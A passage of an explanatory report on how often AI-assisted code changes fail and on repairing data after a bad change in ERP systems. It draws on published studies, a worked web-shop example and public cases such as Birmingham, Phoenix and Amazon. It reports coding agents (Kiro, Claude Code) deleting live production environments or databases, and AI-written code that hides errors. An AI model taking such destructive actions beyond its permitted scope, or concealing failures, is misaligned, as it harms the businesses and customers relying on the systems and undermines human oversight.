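Issues more than nine months old were about as likely to have survived (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). Perhaps developers remove most issues early or not at all, but the older and newer commits may also differ in other ways. Deleting or rewriting a file counts as removing its issues, even if nobody had noticed them.

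Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-assisted commits with human-written code, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace. The 22.7% could therefore be better or worse than normal. They found that AI-assisted commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added more correctness and security issues than they removed.

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares AI-assisted code with code written by people, using 470 open-source changes. CodeRabbit found an average of 10.83 issues per change in the 320 that showed signs of AI involvement, about 1.7 times the 6.45 in the other 150. Logic and correctness problems, such as wrong business rules and settings, were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability problems were more than three times as common.

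CodeRabbit sells an AI review tool, so it benefits if people believe that AI-written code needs more review. Its numbers also count issues found in review, not production defects, and a real issue may never cost the company money. CodeRabbit says it couldn't confirm who wrote the changes in its human group. If some of them were AI-written, the real difference would probably be larger.

Counting issues per change is a bigger problem because it ignores the length of each change. If the AI-written changes in this sample were much longer than the others, as they were in the C++ study, they could have 1.7 times as many issues per change but fewer per line.

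### Incidents and change failure rates in 2026

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, is probably the best-known source on how often software releases fail. It uses the change failure rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair, for example by going back to the previous version. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) summarizes a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. In the survey, greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but also with less stable releases.

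The survey results don't show how many more releases failed. Harvey told TechTarget that DORA measured the effects in standard deviations, which are relative to how much respondents' answers varied. Converting them into failures per 100 releases would require more information. The results also rely on respondents' own accounts of their teams, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways from those that don't.

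As of July 2026, the latest report listed on DORA's website was a guide to calculating the financial return on AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the change failure rate in the guide's sample calculator rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. This increase is an assumption, not a measurement. DORA's researchers say in *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) that the calculator contains many assumptions that each company has to adapt.

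Companies that sell tools for measuring developers' work have published measurements. One of them, Faros, has data from 22,000 developers and more than 4,000 teams. Its article *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes a table of Faros' own 2026 findings, which shows 242.7% more production incidents per merged change and 16.2% more merged changes per developer. Readers can easily attribute these numbers to DORA because the article is about DORA's report.

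Together, Faros's two figures imply that incidents per developer rose about fourfold, yet the same table shows only 54% more bugs per developer. Both can be true if companies now record incidents more thoroughly or if bugs have become more serious, but the difference is large enough to call for caution. A percentage increase also doesn't show the starting rate, and most teams would hardly notice a rise from one incident per 1,000 changes to 3.4.

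CodeRabbit cites another report, in which changes per author rose by 20% and incidents per change by 23.5%. That works out at 48% more incidents per author. Both reports show more changes and more incidents per change, but their estimates of the increase in incidents per change differ by a factor of ten.

DX, which also sells measurement tools, reports greater variation between companies rather than a general increase. In its 2026 data, many companies' change failure rates have moved by up to three percentage points from an industry benchmark of 4%, so one company might have a rate of 1% and another 7%. DX thinks AI amplifies this variation but didn't create it.

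Surveys about outages are even weaker evidence of the failure rate. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organizations have had outages because of AI-written code. That share could reflect a high failure rate or simply a large number of changes. A company that releases 2,000 AI-written changes, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, has an 86% chance of at least one outage.

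Sponsors can also influence such surveys. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes one that a research firm carried out for Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the causes of software failures. Well-known cases such as the Amazon outages show how much damage a change can do, but not how often such damage occurs.

### Why the results disagree

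The agents rank differently by issues per commit than by revert rate. Devin introduced the fewest issues per commit of the five tools that Liu and colleagues compared, but had the highest revert rate in Kraishan's study. Claude introduced the most issues per commit, while Claude Code's revert rate was close to the human rate. The two studies cover different projects and periods, but automatic warnings and reverts also reflect different problems, because a program's tidiness doesn't determine whether it does the right thing.

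A low number of visible failures can also mean that the code is hiding errors. Parris found more code that conceals errors in AI-written files than in human-written ones. If an interface hides rejected invoices, nobody sees a reason to revert it, so it looks better in the statistics than one that stops with an error message.

Which tasks agents are given may matter as much as how failure is measured. Suppose that easy changes fail 2% of the time and hard ones 10%, whoever writes them. If agents get 80 easy and 20 hard changes and people get the reverse, 3.6% of the agents' changes will fail, compared with 8.4% of the people's. The agents will appear more than twice as reliable, although they are no better at either kind of work. An ERP team would see this effect in its figures if it had agents change screen labels and left the pricing rules to senior developers.

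Kraishan acknowledges that users choose which tasks to give to which agent, and that this could explain part of the results. Task choice could also help explain why agents did well in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026). That study found edits that could break other code, for example by altering a function that other programs call, in 11.3% of agents' changes and 21.2% of people's. People may have had more of the work that requires changing existing functions.

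A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same task. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to do this by having agents solve issues that developers solved before 2021, then comparing both solutions with automatic checks. This removes the problem of task selection, but the study won't measure failures in production because the agents' solutions will never run there.

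The amount of checking before release also differs. Tran and colleagues studied a company where changes normally pass through central review and automatic checks, whereas public GitHub projects range from strict to careless. Revert rates in both settings reflect the whole process the code went through, including the people involved. Neither Tran and colleagues nor Kraishan compared the reverts of reviewed and unreviewed changes, and Liu and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how review affects the time issues survive. There is good reason to think that unreviewed changes fail more often, but these studies don't show by how much.

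All of the code studied is older than the current models. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, CodeRabbit's report dates from December 2025, and the data from Tran and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues end in spring 2026. Tran and colleagues couldn't tell which models wrote which code, so they don't know whether early models caused most of the problems. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on the same task, but companies also give them larger and harder tasks, so the failure rate per change may not fall as quickly as the models improve.

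### What carries over to ERP code

None of these studies covers ERP code, so they provide no defect rate for ERP code written by agents or by people. The experiments with ABAP, AL and Odoo measure how often agents complete a test task, not how often released changes fail.

Reverts are probably the least useful measure in an ERP project. Developers mostly have to undo ABAP changes by hand, so they have more reason to correct the code with another edit. Many errors also take longer than 90 days to appear. If an agent changes the calculation of annual customer bonuses in April, the company may not notice a mistake until it pays the bonuses in January.

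In DORA's survey, teams with tightly coupled systems, where a change in one part easily affects others, saw little or no benefit from AI. ERP modules fit that description fairly well, so ERP teams will probably benefit less than average. However, this result concerns benefits and doesn't show that ERP changes fail more often.

A project team can measure its own failure rate, but a small number of changes gives only a rough estimate. If 15 of 300 changes fail, the observed rate is 5%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The team would need about 8,000 changes from before it adopted agents and another 8,000 from afterwards to reliably detect an increase from 5% to 6%, as in DORA's sample calculator. At 250 changes a month, collecting the second group alone would take more than two and a half years.

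Keeping a log of failures is more practical. When somebody corrects an error in production, the team records which change caused it, whether an agent wrote that change, whether a person read it before release, and how many records were wrong. After a few months the log will be too short for precise percentages, but long enough to show, for example, that most serious errors came from changes to one interface.

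The incident log contains only errors that somebody has noticed, so the team should also look for ones nobody has noticed. It could choose 50 agent-written changes at random from those that affect the ledger and, after the next month-end closing, ask the accounts department to check a few postings from each. If the accountants find three faulty changes and the log contains only one of them, the failure rate calculated from it is too low.

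## Limiting and repairing the damage from a bad change

A developer can revert a bad code change in minutes, but the wrong orders, postings and payments it created stay in the ERP system, and other systems have often already acted on them. Most of the repair is therefore correcting data, and how long that takes depends on how many records the faulty code processed before somebody stopped it.

### What a revert leaves behind

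The furniture maker's web-shop program recorded ten boxes of chairs as ten chairs. Suppose an agent fixes this by multiplying every quantity of chairs by four. Orders for boxes are now right, but the shop also sells single chairs, and an order for two becomes an order for eight. Nobody reviews the change. Three days later, a customer calls about six unwanted chairs. By then the program has processed 60 orders for boxes correctly and turned 100 orders for two single chairs into orders for eight.

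The 100 wrong orders have reached different stages:

| Stage | Orders | What is wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet shipped | 30 | The system has reserved eight chairs instead of two | Reduce the order to two chairs |
| Shipped, no invoice yet | 40 | The customer has six extra chairs | Collect the chairs or agree on a price for them |
| Invoiced, unpaid | 20 | The invoice is also $1,800 too high | The same, plus a credit note |
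| Paid by card | 10 | The customer has also paid $1,800 too much | The same, plus a refund |

The company has shipped 420 chairs that nobody ordered and overbilled customers by $54,000. Reverting the change would not correct any of this, and it would bring back the old error in orders for boxes.

The wrong quantities have also spread to other systems. The warehouse has received delivery instructions and the bank has collected money. The ERP system's planning run may have ordered wood to replace chairs that should still be in stock. The shop may show chairs as sold out and turn customers away.

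Restoring a backup from before the change would remove the wrong orders from the ERP system, along with everything else staff had entered in those three days. The chairs would still be in the customers' homes, and the bank's records would no longer match the ledger.

A backup is the right remedy for lost data. The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live database, which held years of course data, while updating the site with Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). A setup mistake on a new laptop had made the live system look safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

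### Repairing the data step by step

The team first stops the interface so that new orders wait in a queue. The team also has to block delivery and invoicing for the orders already in the ERP system, or the warehouse will ship the remaining 30 the next morning. Somebody should save the message logs and a copy of the faulty program at this point, since many systems delete old logs automatically.

Next, the team finds the affected records by comparing each order since the change reached production with the shop's own record. The ERP system alone isn't enough, because an order for eight chairs there could be a correct order for two boxes. The team can't rely on complaints either, since some customers will keep the chairs and say nothing. The list of affected orders should show each order's delivery, invoice and payment, and whether a clerk has already corrected it by hand, so that nobody corrects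 it twice.

Agents can help here because the work is mostly reading. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. One night it delivered a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm, and the on-call engineer read it and decided what to do. About 97% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and the team can restrict the rest. This account comes from Kiro's own developers and concerns stalled responses, not wrong ledger entries. But an ERP team could divide the work similarly, with a read-only agent compiling the list and an accountant checking a sample.

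The accounts department then posts correcting entries. Each one cancels all or part of an earlier entry and refers to it, and the earlier entry stays unchanged so that anyone can follow what happened. If a customer returns six chairs, a credit note reduces revenue and the customer's debt by $1,800. The return raises inventory by $1,200 and reduces the cost of sales by the same amount. If the customer keeps the six chairs for $250 each, the credit note is for only $300 and nothing goes back into stock. Someone from sales therefore has to settle each case before accounts can post the correction.

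If the month has already closed, the company can post the correction in the current month or reopen the old one. If it has already published figures or filed a tax return based on the wrong entries, its accountants also have to decide whether the error is large enough to justify correcting them.

At 15 minutes per order, correcting 100 orders takes 25 hours. Correcting 3,000 would take 750 hours, so the team would want a program to do it. The program posts to the ledger, so it needs a full human review even if it will run only once. The team should try it on five orders first and have it mark each original document as corrected, so that a second run skips it. If an agent writes the program, it should start in a new session from a list that people have checked, because the agent that caused the error may still treat every chair order as an order for boxes.

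The team can now repair the interface and process the waiting orders, which keep their original reference numbers. If a receiving system rejects repeated reference numbers to prevent duplicate invoices, it will also reject a corrected version of an earlier message that reuses the old number. The team then has to send a cancellation or an amendment that refers to the original message. If the warehouse's system accepts neither, somebody has to phone the warehouse before the next truck leaves.

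Next, the team reconciles the records of the shop, the ERP system, the warehouse and the bank order by order, because errors can cancel out in the totals. When the records match, the team can release the queue in small batches and compare each batch with the shop before sending the next.

Finally, the team writes down what an auditor will need:

- the cause of the error and the times at which the faulty version entered and left production
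- how the team searched for affected records
- each original document number with its correcting document
- who approved the corrections and how the reconciliation came out

The team should also record how the change got past the controls, and check whether other changes got past them the same way. If reviewers skipped this change because the queue was too long, they probably skipped others that week.

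### Birmingham's Oracle ledger

Errors are much harder to repair when the system has to keep running. Birmingham City Council, in England, replaced a heavily customised SAP system with Oracle Fusion in April 2022. No coding agents were involved. The replacement failed seriously enough that the council's auditor, Grant Thornton, issued a public interest report under the Local Audit and Accountability Act. Birmingham City Council's *Notice of Public Interest Report* (2025) announced the report in February 2025.

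Computer Weekly's *Auditor* reports that Grant Thornton concluded the council had gone live without properly understanding the risk. The council then couldn't adequately control its finances in 2022/23, 2023/24 or into 2024/25. The auditor put the total cost, including the investment needed to fix the system, at least £90 million over the original budget. In the business case, the project was expected to save £10.9 million over nine years.

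Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, reports that after the launch the council built up 70,000 errors in transactions where its cash records should have matched the bank's. In September 2023, just over 9,000 were left, with a net value of more than £73 million. The council was spending £500,000 a month on manual workarounds.

Staff were also correcting old errors while new ones arrived. A report quoted in Computer Weekly's *Birmingham City Council needs a further £45m to fix ‘disastrous’ Oracle system* found that the system was "still posting transactions incorrectly". Finance staff had to move entries to the right cost centres by hand, which delayed closing the previous year's accounts by another six months. A council has to keep paying staff and suppliers, so it can't leave those payments in a queue for a day as the furniture maker can with its web orders.

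The £90 million includes the cost of implementing the system again, so it isn't an estimate of what one bad interface costs. Grant Thornton also found problems well beyond the software, including weak governance, high staff turnover and users who weren't ready for the new system. Computer Weekly notes that the auditor considered the Oracle project a contributory factor in the council's financial position, not a fundamental one.

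### Amazon's outages and the two accounts of them

The best-known cases of damage linked to coding agents occurred at Amazon, and the company disputes much of what newspapers reported. The incidents involved a cloud service and a web shop, not an ERP system.

The first dispute is about the 13-hour outage of December 2025, when Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated the environment behind AWS Cost Explorer, the cost calculator for Amazon's cloud customers. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the *Financial Times* report, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. According to the report, Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, and they could make such changes without the second approval normally required.

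In its published reply, Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The company argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length or mention a deletion. The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, which involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

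The two accounts of the December outage disagree more about the cause than about the events. Amazon accepts that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and it later made peer review mandatory for production access. The remedy is the same whether the fault lay with the AI or with the person who configured its access. A person with those permissions could have deleted the environment too, but most engineers would hesitate to delete a live system to fix a problem.

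The second dispute concerns Amazon's online shop, which had four severe incidents in a week in early March 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody removed that reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which had seen both versions.

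Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says its systems then let the error spread further than it should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates the company's two replies to February 20 and March 11.

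Business Insider used internal documents to report on two incidents at Amazon's online store, and NDTV repeats its figures. On March 2, the store showed wrong delivery times at checkout and lost 120,000 orders, and Amazon's AI tool Q was one of the causes. On March 5, it lost 6.3 million orders after somebody released a change without following the formal documentation and approval process. If these figures are right, the larger incident had no reported link to AI. A change can bypass such a process whether a person or an agent writes the code.

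Amazon also disputes reports of what it did next. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites the *Financial Times*, junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they don't, and said in its own statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false.

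NDTV reports a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change and record it in an approval tool. If the reset applied to everyone's changes, Amazon could impose it and still deny having a special rule for AI users. But that wouldn't explain the reported senior sign-off, so other companies shouldn't cite the sign-off rule as established practice at Amazon.

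### Limits on what an agent can do in production

The December outage is a reason for ERP teams to give agents read-only access to production by default. If an agent has to write there, a second person can approve write access to the specific objects for an hour or two. The agent should not have permission to delete data or access the backups.

These limits belong in the ERP system and the database, because settings in the agent's own software are easier to relax. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorization before it acts unless the user configures it differently. Claude Code has similar settings, and Nolan reports that some developers let it act with fewer interruptions to save time. A team close to its cutover will be tempted to do the same. Grigorev wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

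However, restricting the agent's access wouldn't have prevented the wrong chair orders. The web-shop program needs permission to create sales orders, and it created these by running its code as written. Once faulty code is in production, containing the damage requires limits on the program itself.

### One plant first

A team can release a change to one part of the company before the rest. In SAP, that part might be one company code (a legal entity with its own accounts) or one plant, such as a factory or warehouse. If the first plant handles a tenth of the web orders, the faulty conversion would produce about 10 wrong orders in three days instead of 100.

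A transport doesn't do this automatically, because importing it replaces the program for every plant in that system. The developer has to build in a switch, usually a table that lists the plants using the new rule. The switch also lets the team turn the new rule off quickly, without another transport. But changing the table has the same effect as releasing code, so the people who approve code releases should approve table changes too.

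The first plant has to resemble the others. A plant that sells only boxes would show no errors, and the team would then release the fault everywhere with more confidence. The trial should also last long enough to include an invoice run and, if the change affects the accounts, a month-end closing. Some changes can't be trialled, such as a new account structure that every plant must start using on the same day.

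Canada's federal government had planned such a trial, a pilot with one department, for its payroll system Phoenix. Phoenix was meant to replace a system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The people in charge cancelled the pilot in June 2015 because of major defects in critical functions, according to a summary from NIK, Poland's national audit office. Those defects were a good reason to delay the launch and repeat the pilot, but the government launched Phoenix in 2016 without having tested it as a whole.

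### Caps and alerts

A cap stops a program when a value or a count becomes too large. A cap on the value of a single order would not have stopped the chair orders, because eight chairs for $2,400 is an ordinary order. A cap on the number of orders would have worked better. If the new version had paused after its first 20 chair orders so that a clerk could compare them with the shop, the clerk would have found about 12 wrong.

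Caps on value work well for payments and refunds. If a refund program can pay out no more than $50,000 a day, and somebody reconciles its payments every evening, a fault can cost about $50,000 before anyone notices. Without the cap, the loss could be as large as the account balance. The program should hold payments above the limit for a person to release, because discarding them would create a new error. Neither the program nor an agent should be able to raise the limit.

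An alert compares a total with an expected value and tells somebody when they differ. For the chairs, yesterday's total would be a poor basis for comparison because the repair was supposed to increase it. Suppose the 60 orders for boxes were for two boxes each. Over the three days, the three possible totals would be:

| Version of the program | Chairs in the ERP system |
|---|---|
| Old version, boxes counted as chairs | 320 |
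| Correct version | 680 |
| Agent's version | 1,280 |

A team that expected an increase might see 1,280 and think the repair had worked, even though the shop's own records would show that customers had ordered 680 chairs. An alert should therefore use the source system's total where possible and go to someone with the authority to stop the interface at night or on a weekend.

### Returning to the old process

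If the repair will take days, the company needs another way to process orders. For the web shop, clerks could type the orders into the ERP system from a list. At four minutes each, 200 orders a day take a little over 13 hours, so two clerks could manage. The company should rehearse this for an afternoon before the release, because the list may lack delivery addresses or only one clerk may have permission to enter orders.

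Reversing the cutover of a whole ERP system is much harder. Every order, invoice and payment since the cutover exists only in the new system, and staff would have to re-enter them in the old one. After a few weeks this is hardly possible. The team should therefore decide before the cutover how long going back will remain an option, who can order it and what would justify it. One rule might be to go back if more than 1% of invoices are wrong on the second day.

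The plan has to cover a system that runs but produces wrong results. The contingency plan for Phoenix dealt mostly with what to do if the system failed to run, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *An ‘incomprehensible failure’*. Phoenix ran but paid people the wrong amounts. Staff who had been paid incorrectly were owed about half a billion dollars, according to an audit summary by Digital.govt.nz, a New Zealand government site.

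The repair is still unfinished. A later audit found a backlog of more than 233,000 pay transactions, affecting at least 133,000 employees, as of September 30, 2025, according to Global Payroll Association's *Phoenix backlog must be cleared to avoid old errors infecting new system* (2026). Global News reports that Canada is preparing to replace Phoenix and that the auditor general has warned the new system could end up with similar errors if the government doesn't clear the backlog first. A company planning to migrate its data should likewise correct known errors before the cutover, while the people who understand the old records are still there.
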